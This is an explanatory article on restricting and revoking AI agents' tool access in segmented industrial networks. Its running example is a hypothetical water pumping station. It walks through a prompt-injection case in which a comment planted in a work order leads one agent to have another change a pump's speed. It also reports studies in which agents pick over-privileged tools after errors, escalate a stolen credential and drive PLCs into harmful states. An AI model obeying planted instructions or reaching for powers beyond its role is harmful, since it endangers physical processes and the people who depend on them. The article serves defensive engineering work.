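# Limiting and Withdrawing AI Agents' Tool Access in Segmented Industrial Networks

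## What is an agent's tool access, and how does an industrial network differ from an office network?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a named function that another program provides, such as one that looks up a customer record or reads a pressure gauge. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with particular arguments, and the agent's tool access is the set of tool calls that the software around it will carry out. In an office, that set might cover email and calendars, while in a waterworks or refinery it can include calls that open a valve or change the speed of a motor.

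Machinery of that kind belongs to operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Information technology (IT) handles business data. Most ideas from access control, which governs who may use what on a computer, apply to agents with little change. The assumption that software can reach the system that grants access is less reliable in industrial networks. Office software usually can, so it can learn fairly soon that someone has withdrawn a permission. An industrial site may lose that connection for hours, sometimes because its operators cut it on purpose, while the pumps keep running.

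Agents that act on a physical process still seem to be uncommon. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026) place most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, where an agent monitors equipment, flags anomalies and leaves the decision to an operator. This is their professional judgement as engineers at a firm that builds industrial control systems, and they give no count. They also report that engineers and operators on the plant floor are already trying AI tools on their own, often without rules for how those tools may interact with critical systems.

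### From the model's output to the pump

A language model only produces output, usually text. That output can move equipment in a plant only if ordinary programs read it and act on it, and those programs can limit what the agent does. Suppose an agent's task calls for a pump to run at 55 percent of its maximum speed.

1. The application that runs the agent, called the host, asks a tool server which tools it offers. The host puts the answer into the model's input: each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
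2. The model writes out a choice, here the name `set_pump_speed` and the argument 55.
3. A client, the component of the host that talks to one particular server, packs the name and the argument into a request and sends it.
4. The tool server checks the request and translates it into a command for the programmable logic controller (PLC), the small rugged computer that runs the pump. Typically the command writes a number into one of the controller's memory locations, or registers.
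5. The controller changes the motor's speed. The server sends back a result, the host adds it to the model's input, and the model picks the next step.

Clients and servers usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) called it the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

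Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client sends `tools/list` to find out which tools are available and `tools/call` to run one. The schema can limit an argument, for example to a whole number from 40 to 60, and the server must validate every input. If a value is out of range, the server normally returns an error message that the model can use to correct the value and try again. This is convenient for a weather lookup, but with a pump it means that a refused call may lead straight to another attempt, which is a good reason for the specification's requirement that servers also limit the rate of calls.

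The protocol ends at the tool server, so it doesn't cover how the server communicates with the pump's controller or whether the controller would accept the same command from another machine.

MCP also leaves parts of authorization to the builder. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes it optional, but if a builder includes it over HTTP, the ordinary protocol of the web, the client must attach an access token to every request. A token is a type of credential, meaning a piece of data that proves an identity or carries a permission. The server refuses a call if the token has expired or doesn't cover that call. In the second case, its reply should name the permissions needed, and the client can then ask the authorization server, which issues tokens, for a broader one. The builder of the authorization server decides how it evaluates that request.

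NSA's criticisms date from May 2026 and concern the previous version of the protocol. The agency found that many implementations had no authentication, and that those with it often did not separate permission to read from permission to change. The protocol set no mandatory rules for renewing or revoking tokens, and it left the design of audit logs to implementers. The current version, from July, helps somewhat. It abolished sessions, so each request is now self-contained, and it put the tool's name in a header at the front of the message, where a gateway can read it and block the call without opening the rest. A tool's builder can also have certain arguments copied into headers, but only if they are whole numbers, text or true-or-false values, so a pump speed of 52.5 percent does not qualify. Authorization is still optional.

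The specification also lets a server tailor its list of tools to the caller's permissions, so a read-only agent's list omits `set_pump_speed`. This keeps unneeded tools out of the model's input. It is weak protection by itself because a client can still send a call for an unlisted tool, so the server must also check permissions on each call.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* makes the host responsible for applying security policies and handling users' consent. The host is also the application that runs the agent, so a plant that relied on it alone would be trusting the software it wanted to restrain.

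### Least privilege and the guard at the door

The standard rule for how much access a program should have is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Their reasoning applies even when a program isn't malicious, such as when an agent misreads a gauge.

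Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor carries. Present-day systems usually split the guard's work between two components. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point, which every tool call must pass through, carries out that decision. This split lets one decision point serve many enforcement points and lets an administrator change a rule in one place. The drawback is that an enforcement point may depend on a decision point located elsewhere.

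Two more of their principles apply to agents. The first is that access should require explicit permission, so that anything nobody thought about stays forbidden. The second, which they called complete mediation, is that the system should check every access to every object. They were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because when someone's authority changes, every remembered result has to be updated.

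Saltzer and Schroeder also noticed that withdrawing access is awkward. If an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may be severely disruptive. When the interrupted user is an agent partway through changing a pump's speed, the disruption is physical. They also argued that a protection mechanism that fails by refusing access fails safely because people will quickly notice, but at a waterworks people may notice only after a tank has overflowed.

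### Levels, zones and one-way links

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, uses the model to classify where AI is used.

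| Level | What it holds | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory control for one process | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
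| 4 and 5 | Business networks | AI agents and language models for workflow; joint analysis of IT and OT data |

According to this account, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while the lower levels use narrower predictive models. The command that changes a pump's speed goes to level 1, so an agent that issues it must either send it down across several boundaries or run much closer to the process than language models usually do.

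A level indicates how far an asset is from the process, but very little about its security. The international standard IEC 62443 addresses security with zones and conduits. A zone groups assets that share security requirements, and a conduit is the controlled path between zones or from a zone to an external network, as summarised in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026). A pump's ordinary controller and the safety system that can stop the pump may be at the same level but in separate zones. Medam and Quinelato also point out that work on zones tends to stop at the security functions a whole zone needs and seldom sets rules for each identity. Such rules matter for agents because two agents can share a conduit but need quite different permissions.

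A plant normally puts a buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between its business network and its control network. OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes on NIST's industrial security guide, gives the recommended layout as an enterprise zone, a buffer with shared services, a control zone and an isolated safety zone. Machines on either side of the buffer exchange data through a server in it rather than directly. For example, that server can download security updates from a vendor and pass them to the control equipment, which then doesn't need an internet connection.

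Some boundaries are stricter and let data through in only one direction. A data diode enforces this in hardware, so no change of settings can reverse it. A tool call cannot cross a diode because it needs a request in one direction and a reply in the other. If the diode points out of the plant, an agent outside can still study the readings the plant sends, but no one outside can send a message through it to withdraw the permissions of an agent inside.

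### What the equipment will bear

In April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which gives guidance on bringing zero trust to plants. Under zero trust, no user or device is trusted merely because of where it sits on the network, and the system keeps validating access by identity, context and risk. The agencies warned that applying IT methods wholesale to operational technology (OT) is neither reasonable nor feasible, in large part because of the age and duties of the equipment.

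Many plants run continuously, which leaves few openings to patch, test or reconfigure anything. Offices can often accept some downtime, but plants can tolerate very little disruption. Changes therefore go through a formal review of their engineering, safety and effect on operations, and the agencies want changes to access policies to go through it as well. Tightening an agent's permissions might take an administrator a minute in an office, but in a plant the change may have to wait for a review board unless the board has already approved the tighter setting.

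The equipment also lasts for decades, and older components may no longer have security support. Some are so fragile that a routine network scan can take them offline.

Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, which is probably the most serious constraint on limiting an agent's tool access. Secure versions of several industrial protocols exist, but sites often leave the security features off to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older devices. Medam and Quinelato describe legacy PLCs that accept commands from any sender in Modbus, a simple and widespread industrial protocol. An identity check at the edge of the network controls who gets in, but it cannot distinguish a request to read a register from a request to overwrite one. Because these controllers don't check tokens, revoking an agent's token has no effect unless some component in front of them enforces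 the revocation.

Logging is often minimal too. If anyone is to reconstruct what an agent did, the record will mostly have to come from the tool server or the enforcement point, because the device may keep none. (The guidance deals at length with separate identity systems for IT and OT, with the guarded "jump hosts" through which remote users enter, and with emergency access.)

Last, CISA and its co-authors advise that each zone sustain its critical functions with as little reliance on outside networks as possible, which is in tension with zero trust. A zone does not meet that standard if every tool call needs approval from a distant control centre, but without any such check it has no way to detect that the control centre has withdrawn a permission. Most of the difficulty in governing agents at industrial sites comes from trying to keep zones independent while still being able to withdraw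 permissions centrally.

### Why a site loses contact

Distance can put parts of an industrial network out of reach. Wells, substations and pumping stations lie far from the people who run them, and radio or telephone links fail in bad weather or when a mast loses power. Maintenance also limits when systems can be reached. Patches to OT systems often need scheduled downtime, and operators frequently open a vendor's remote connection only for a stated maintenance window. Systems behind a data diode are permanently out of reach of inbound messages.

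Staff may also disconnect systems deliberately during a cyber incident. Under the 2026 guidance, plants should decide in advance when and where this should happen and who is authorised to do it. Security staff and operators should also work out together which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long, because a hasty disconnection can itself cause a safety incident or a shutdown.

Engineers call any period in which two parts of a network cannot exchange messages a partition. Its cause affects whether staff can change an agent's permissions beforehand. Before planned maintenance, they can shorten or suspend the agent's access while the link still works. If a radio fails, they get no warning. An incident is the most awkward case, because the suspicion that leads staff to cut off a site may also make them want to withdraw an agent's permissions, and if they disconnect the site first,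 they can no longer send the withdrawal.

### The pumping station

Take an invented but ordinary case: a remote water pumping station, joined to its control centre by a radio link that can fail for six hours. Three agents work there. They run on a computer at the station, language model included, so they carry on when the radio is down. Krans and Idzikowski give the usual case for such local hosting: responses are quicker and operational data stays inside the plant's own boundary, at the price of more expense and complexity. The authority that grants and withdraws the agents' permissions is at the control centre. From the business side inward, the network looks like this:

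| Part of the network | Purdue level | What is there | Link to the next part inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business network | 4 and 5 | Work-order system | Firewall |
| Buffer network | Between 3 and 4 | Server that relays work orders | Firewall |
| Control centre | 3 | Operators, and the authority over permissions | Two-way radio |
| Station's agent zone | 3 | The three agents and their tool server | One conduit |
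| Station's control zone | 0 to 2 | Pump, gauges, PLC, local screen | One-way link, outward from the safety zone |
| Station's safety zone | Separate | Safety system that stops the pump at dangerous pressure | None |

Each agent has a role, which is a named set of permissions for a job. The observer agent reads measurements such as flow, pressure and pump speed. The maintenance agent also reads them and files work orders, which wait at the station whenever the radio is down. The operations agent reads the measurements and sets the pump's speed, but only between 40 and 60 percent of maximum and with at most two calls a minute. No agent may write to the safety system, and the one-way link also enforces this rule in hardware by letting the system send out its status but blocking any incoming commands.

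So a call from the operations agent for 55 percent should succeed, and a call for 70 percent should fail. A call for 55 percent should also fail if it comes from the maintenance agent, or if it is the operations agent's third within a minute. But the radio link might drop, and the control centre might decide a moment later that the operations agent has become unreliable. If the agent's permission stays in force until the link returns six hours later, the agent can make 720 speed changes in the meantime, all within its limits.

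## What can go wrong when an agent has too much access, and should it be able to change a physical process at all?

Seven hundred and twenty speed changes could do harm if the operations agent lacked a good reason for any of them. The agent may be following instructions that someone planted in what it reads, it may be wrong, or a thief may be using its credential. The commands may also come from a different AI tool that runs inside an engineer's logged-in session and has all of the engineer's access. These causes need separate treatment because a limit that contains one can be useless against another.

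*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes most of these risks. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published this guidance in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand). Its examples concern office work such as procurement and customer support, but it is easy to see how the same faults could affect a pumping station.

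### Four routes to a bad command

A language model receives its task and the data it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. At the pumping station, measurements are mostly numbers and leave little room for instructions, but work orders are free text. Suppose the tool that files work orders also returns comments on earlier ones. An intruder on the business network adds a comment stating that the pump must run at 60 percent until further notice. Because the relay exists to carry such comments, this one crosses two firewalls and the radio link as ordinary data, and the maintenance agent reads it.

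The maintenance agent has no permission to set the pump's speed, so the tool server would refuse its request. The agent can still file false work orders. If the agents can exchange messages, it can also ask the operations agent to make the change. The operations agent then requests a speed of 60 percent, which is within its limits, and the server carries out the call. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe this as a confused deputy, where someone with few privileges gets a trusted program to use its greater privileges.

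An agent can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, and agents sometimes pursue a goal in a way that nobody intended. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they would require restarts. An operations agent told to save electricity might hold the pump at 40 percent through the morning peak while pressure in the town falls. If a level gauge sticks at "low", the agent might keep the pump at 60 percent although the tank is already full. The limit of two calls a minute doesn't help much here, since a single call is enough to cause the problem.

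Attackers can steal an agent's secret keys or tokens if an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. Anyone who holds the operations agent's token can call `set_pump_speed` directly, bypassing the model, so the agent's training and instructions have no effect on the call. The tool server still applies the range and the rate limit, because they belong to the role, but its log attributes the attacker's calls to the agent, which may delay detection.

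A thief may also be able to turn one credential into much wider access. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a ranking of 18 AI models by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm. Testers gave one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a stolen employee credential, and it took administrator control on every attempt. The test did not involve industrial equipment, but an intruder with administrator control of the station's computer could probably bypass the tool server and send commands straight to the controller, which may not check who sent them.

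The engineer's session is the least visible of the four. An engineer at the control centre logs in to a workstation that can reprogram the pump's PLC, then starts an AI assistant on the same machine to help find a fault. The assistant sends its commands under the engineer's login, so it could change the PLC's program. It has none of the station's three roles and never contacts the tool server, where the 40 to 60 percent limit is. ASD's ACSC and its partners list unintended role inheritance among the ways agents acquire more access than they need, and this is a plain case of it. It may also be a common one, since Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are trying AI tools without clear rules.

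Tight limits on the operations agent's role therefore contain planted instructions, mistakes and the simpler uses of a stolen token, because those calls all go through the tool server. The limits do not affect the engineer's assistant, which the plant has to deal with separately by giving every AI tool its own login and keeping such tools off machines where an engineer's session is open. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners recommend that logs record an AI system under an identity distinct from those of users and machines. A plant cannot do this while the assistant uses a person's login.

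### Do agents choose more power than they need?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the agent chooses among the actions they allow. Suppose the contractor who installed the station's tool server left in a general-purpose tool, `write_register`, which can write any number to any of the controller's memory locations. The operations agent could then set the pump to 55 percent with either `write_register` or `set_pump_speed`, but only `set_pump_speed` checks the range. How often do agents pick the more powerful tool when the ordinary one would do?

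Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, measured this with eight language models and ToolPrivBench, an existing set of 544 test scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a task and six simulated tools, any one of which can finish the job. Three are ordinary, and the other three have broader access, change more than necessary or bypass a safeguard. One task is to change an employee's manager in a company's records. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a powerful one writes directly to the employee database.

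The scenarios also make the first call to each ordinary tool return a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance. A second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work on the first call. A model has five turns, so it can always finish with ordinary tools if it retries one of them.

Parkinson and colleagues ran every scenario with no guidance, then with two kinds of help, separately and together. The first labelled each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The second told the model to follow least privilege and, after an error, to retry at the same privilege level first. In the table, "early use" is the percentage of scenarios in which the model called a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. "Safe finish" is the percentage it completed without any powerful tool.

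| Model | Early use, no guidance | Early use, labels | Early use, instruction | Early use, both | Safe finish, no guidance | Safe finish, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
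| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Privilege labels reduced early use for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none without them. The reduction seems to be due to the labels' content. When the researchers replaced the labels with equally long notes about response times, early use did not fall significantly for any model, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6 to 30.7 percent.

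But much of the improvement was only delay. With labels alone, DeepSeek-v3.2 tried more of the ordinary tools first, yet the share of scenarios in which it eventually used a powerful one rose from 62.9 to 71.3 percent. In one scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with no guidance switched to a powerful tool after a single error. With labels, it switched after trying all three ordinary tools and getting an error from each. With labels and the instruction together, it called the first tool again and finished. Even with both, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool at some point in 57 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished safely more often with the instruction alone than with both.

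Agents mostly turn to powerful tools after a tool error, at least in the smaller models. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1 percent of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1 percent. The researchers did not run this comparison on the five larger models. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration where everything works may behave differently at a remote station, where radio links drop and old controllers respond slowly.

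Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. It completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Stopping and reporting is arguably the right habit for an agent that controls a pump, provided that someone receives the report. During a radio failure, nobody at the control centre would see it for up to six hours.

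The exact rates seem to depend a good deal on the test set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original ToolPrivBench study reported an early-use rate of 55.9 percent, while Parkinson and colleagues found 12.9 percent with the same scenarios. Comparisons between columns of the table are therefore safer than any single number. Models newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were already available when Parkinson's team ran its tests in October 2026, and the team used one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels. The errors in the tests were also temporary faults. An agent might respond differently to a refusal from an enforcement point, which won't go away on a second attempt.

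Labels take little effort to add. MCP already lets developers attach hints about a tool's effects, although Parkinson and colleagues found no earlier test of whether agents use them. Small inaccuracies may not matter much, since replacing 30 percent of the costs with random numbers left most of the benefit intact in two small models. A more serious problem is that an attacker who can edit a tool's description could mark the most dangerous tool as harmless. The researchers recommend labels as a supplement to enforcement outside the model. At the pumping station, removing `write_register` is a simpler remedy.

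### Why an accepted command may have no lasting effect

A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, many times a second. Each time, it reads its sensors and stored settings, runs its program, and sends new commands to the motors and valves. A number that arrives over the network goes into the controller's memory, and its effect depends on how the program uses that memory location.

A controller's acknowledgement of a write confirms only that it stored the number. The program may not use that number, or it may recalculate the value in every scan and overwrite the number a fraction of a second later. If the number does last, other parts of the process may compensate. For instance, a controller that keeps a tank's level steady will open the outlet further when more water comes in. If the process does move towards a dangerous state, a protective function may stop the equipment.

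In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They connected four commercial PLCs from different makers to computer simulations of four processes, such as a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks. An AI agent with a harmful goal could reach a controller over the network but did not know how to communicate with it or which memory locations mattered. The agent had 100 actions and one hour. Five models made three attempts at each combination of controller and process, for 240 runs in total. The researchers judged success from independent recordings rather than the agents' own reports.

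| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Made a write that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a location that the process used | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Counting every run with an accepted write as a success would have given 141 successes, nearly twice the 75 runs (31 percent of all runs) that achieved a sustained physical effect. The heated vessel shows one reason for the gap. The agent had to hold the temperature above 130°C, but a protective function started cooling at 135°C, which left a range of only five degrees.

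Results differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once in every combination of controller and process. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 runs, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five. The average success rate of 31 percent therefore understates what a capable attacker could do with the best of these models.

The experiment concerned attackers, but its results also suggest a risk for a plant that gives its own agent a write tool. Of the 165 runs that failed, 98 ended before the agent had read any valid data, because it couldn't work out how to communicate with the controller. An agent with `set_pump_speed` doesn't face that obstacle, because the tool's builder has already found the right protocol and chosen a memory location that the program reads its target speed from and doesn't overwrite. If someone hijacks the operations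 agent, it starts at the fourth stage in the table, and 55 percent of the runs that reached that stage went on to the full effect. The comparison isn't exact, because attackers in the experiment could choose their own values and make up to ten successful operations a second, whereas the operations agent is limited to a narrow range and two calls a minute. Those limits provide much of the protection that the agent's ignorance provided in the experiment.

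Read access also matters. When Zhou and colleagues let the agents see more of the process's internal state, the share of runs that reached the full effect after a relevant write rose from 44.2 to 64.0 percent. The observer agent cannot change anything at the pumping station, but an intruder who can would find its readings useful.

Thirty seconds is also a demanding standard, since a brief pressure surge can crack a pipe. In 115 runs, a warning condition or worse lasted five seconds.

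Booz Allen ran a broader laboratory test and made it public in October 2026. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that the AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. Starting from a compromise at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applied the 16-minute figure to moving the equipment as well, so the accounts differ on what it covers.

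The perfect score in one laboratory and the 31 percent in another don't necessarily conflict, because moving a piece of equipment is usually easier than holding a process in a dangerous state against its controls. Booz Allen also sells cyber-defence services, and the laboratory it designed isn't a sample of real plants. Still, its result makes it risky to rely mainly on the boundary between networks for protection. If a model can get from the edge of a network to the control equipment in 15 minutes, plant operators can't assume that people will notice and respond in time.

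### The case against write access, and the case for it

The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is the nearest thing to an official position on agents that act on industrial equipment. Its Purdue table shows language models mainly at the business levels, but this describes typical use and does not prohibit them elsewhere. CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out of the control network to AI systems, so that no AI system has a standing connection into it. They also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI systems may respond too slowly. They warn that when AI systems influence control directly, a problem can grow before operators are aware of it. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recommend that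 plants keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

At the pumping station, two of the three agents fit the preference for outward data. The observer and maintenance agents could both run at the control centre or on the business network, using readings that the station sends out. They would get no new readings while the radio was down, but neither does urgent work. The operations agent, however, has to either send commands inward or run at the station.

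The May 2026 guidance is stricter in its wording but narrower in scope. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. But they wrote it for IT environments, and they refer readers to the December document for governance in industrial settings. Neither publication settles whether a small change to a pump's speed is low-risk. The May guidance suggests classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Raising a pump's speed from 50 to 55 percent looks mild by that test because another call can lower it again, although that would not undo any flooding the change had caused.

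Krans and Idzikowski argue for going further. They expect industrial agents to move in stages towards closed-loop control, in which an agent reads the state of a process, decides what to do and acts without waiting for a person. Their main argument is that people struggle to connect signals from different parts of a plant. In one example, a change to a welding machine creates electrical noise that makes another machine fail now and then. An operator might take a long time to link the two events, even though the evidence is in the data. Agents could find such links sooner and eventually correct the fault themselves.

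They propose that engineers first test an agent's recommendations on a digital twin, a simulation of the real plant, and review the agent's records before changing anything. The earliest deployments would cover narrow, well-understood processes in which an error would do little harm. They also expect people to keep overseeing agents in high-risk settings however well the agents perform, because models that are reliable in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes. Their firm has a commercial interest in this future, but their account is fairly restrained.

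Their examples don't fully support their conclusion. Finding the cause of the electrical noise requires broad access to data. So does their other main example, in which an agent notices that a machine's wear depends on how often it runs and recommends a new maintenance schedule. In both cases, a person could read the recommendation and act on it the same afternoon. These are good arguments for the observer and maintenance agents, but they give little reason to let any agent change a pump's speed.

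A better reason to let an agent change a physical process is that a site can lose contact with its staff. If the radio fails for six hours and demand in the town rises, staff can't act, and neither can an agent that needs their approval. However, an ordinary control program can already raise a pump's speed when pressure falls, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. CISA and its partners advise plants to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. A language-model agent would have to offer something extra, perhaps by combining a note about a worn bearing with the expected demand and choosing a gentler speed. That is plausible, but there seems to be no published record from an operating plant of how often such judgement beats a fixed program or how often it goes wrong.

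The restrictive position also has drawbacks. Human approval works only if the person checks, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode operators' manual skills and their awareness of what a plant is doing. They also note that false alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes. An operator who has approved every recommendation for a month may not look closely at the next one. Approval by a tired or deskilled operator could be a weaker safeguard than a hard limit that a machine enforces every time.

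The two sides partly agree, since the agencies leave room for active control with safeguards and Krans and Idzikowski would keep people in charge of anything hazardous. They disagree about how much evidence a plant needs before it lets an agent act, and on that question the lack of a record from operating plants favours caution. For a particular tool, engineers can ask more concretely whether the process would stay safe under the worst sequence of calls the limits allow, whoever or whatever makes them.

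For the operations agent, one such sequence is a single call for 60 percent, just after the radio fails. Suppose the pump then delivers 120 cubic metres of water an hour, the town uses 50 an hour, and the tank has room for another 300. The tank gains 70 cubic metres an hour and overflows after about four hours and seventeen minutes, well before the link returns. The agent has stayed within its range and used one of its 720 calls. The station's safety system would not intervene, because it responds to dangerous pressure, not to a full tank.

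Besides a range of permitted speeds, the controller therefore needs its own rule that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, whatever speed the agent has requested. Engineers would then have to check what happens if the pump stays at 40 percent and the tank runs low, or if the agent switches between 40 and 60 percent every thirty seconds until something wears out. If the process can tolerate all of these cases, the operator can give the agent write access without having to trust the model much. If it can't, the agent should only recommend a speed and leave the change to a person. Even if the process passes these checks, the assistant in the engineer's session could still rewrite the controller's program and remove the full-tank rule.

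## How is a job role turned into a list of permitted tools and arguments?

Giving the engineer's assistant its own login helps only if the plant also decides what that login may do. The standard method is role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns each identity to a role and lists what the role may do. RBAC was designed mainly for office workers, so it needs some additions before it can restrict a language model in an industrial plant.

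### Roles, sessions and separation of duty

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the model in terms of users, roles and permissions. A permission allows an operation on an object, such as reading a pressure gauge. One relation, UA, pairs users with roles, and another, PA, pairs permissions with roles. During a session, a user activates some or all of their assigned roles. The permissions available in session s are the union over the active roles:

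permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for at least one role r active in s }

A "user" here can be a program. If the plant replaces the operations agent with a newer one, an administrator moves the role to the new agent without changing the individual permissions.

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its junior roles. The hierarchy is a partial order, so some roles may not be ranked relative to each other. At the pumping station, the observer role is junior to both the maintenance and operations roles, which are unranked relative to each other. Administrators don't have to list the observer's permissions again for the other two roles, but any permission they add to the observer role is also granted to the maintenance and operations agents.

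Separation of duty prevents a user from combining conflicting powers. The static form is a pair (role set, n), and no user may be assigned to n or more roles from the set. The station could use ({operations, permission administrator}, 2), so that no agent can both set the pump's speed and widen its own permitted range. A dynamic form lets a user hold conflicting roles but not activate them in the same session.

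These rules apply to one user at a time, but agents can combine their powers by influencing each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes drawing a graph of agents to find such combinations. An arrow runs from one agent to another if their combined reach exceeds a threshold the organisation sets and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. At the station, the maintenance agent writes only work orders, which the operations agent doesn't read. If someone lets the operations agent read them so that it can allow for a worn bearing, free text from the business network can affect the pump.

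### Adding time, place and plant state

Attribute-based access control allows or denies a call based on facts about the requester, the target and the circumstances. A rule might let the operations agent raise the pump's speed only while the tank is less than 80 percent full. Roles alone handle such conditions badly because each combination needs its own role. A plant with three jobs, separate rules for day and night, and three bands of tank level would need 18 roles.

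Attributes avoid that multiplication, but each one has to be correct and available when the agent makes its call. A stuck level gauge, for instance, would defeat the rule about the tank. When the radio is down, the station can still read its own gauge, but it can't get shift information from the control centre. It therefore makes sense to use roles for the basic permissions and add a few conditions that the station can check itself.

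### The four parts of a tool permission

A usable permission needs four parts: a tool, a target, limits on the arguments, and conditions. Specifying only an operation and an object is not enough, because the arguments determine much of a call's effect. The enforcement point allows a call only if it matches all four parts of at least one permission.

| Role | Tool | Target | Argument limits | Conditions |
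|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | `read_measurement` | Flow, pressure, pump speed | One of the three names | None |
| Maintenance | `file_work_order` | Equipment at this station | Fixed form with a text field | None |
| Operations | `set_pump_speed` | The pump | Whole number, 40 to 60 | At most two calls in any 60 seconds |

The safety system doesn't appear, so no agent can write to it. The words "in any 60 seconds" matter too. If a counter simply resets on the minute, an agent can make two calls just before the reset and two just after it, or four within a second or so. (The formal languages for writing such rules are a separate subject.)

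### Why "write register" is too broad

Tool servers for industrial equipment may offer only general-purpose tools rather than narrow ones such as `set_pump_speed`. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype set of adapters that expose industrial protocols to AI assistants through MCP. The Modbus adapter has 17 tools, including several that write to a controller's registers. The adapter for OPC UA, a newer protocol in which equipment publishes its data as named nodes, has seven, including tools to browse, read and write nodes.

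A setting called `MODBUS_WRITES_ENABLED` turns writing on or off for the whole Modbus adapter. When writing is on, the adapter checks that a value is a whole number from 0 to 65,535, the range a 16-bit register can hold. It rejects 70,000 but accepts 100, even if the register holds a pump speed that should never exceed 60 percent.

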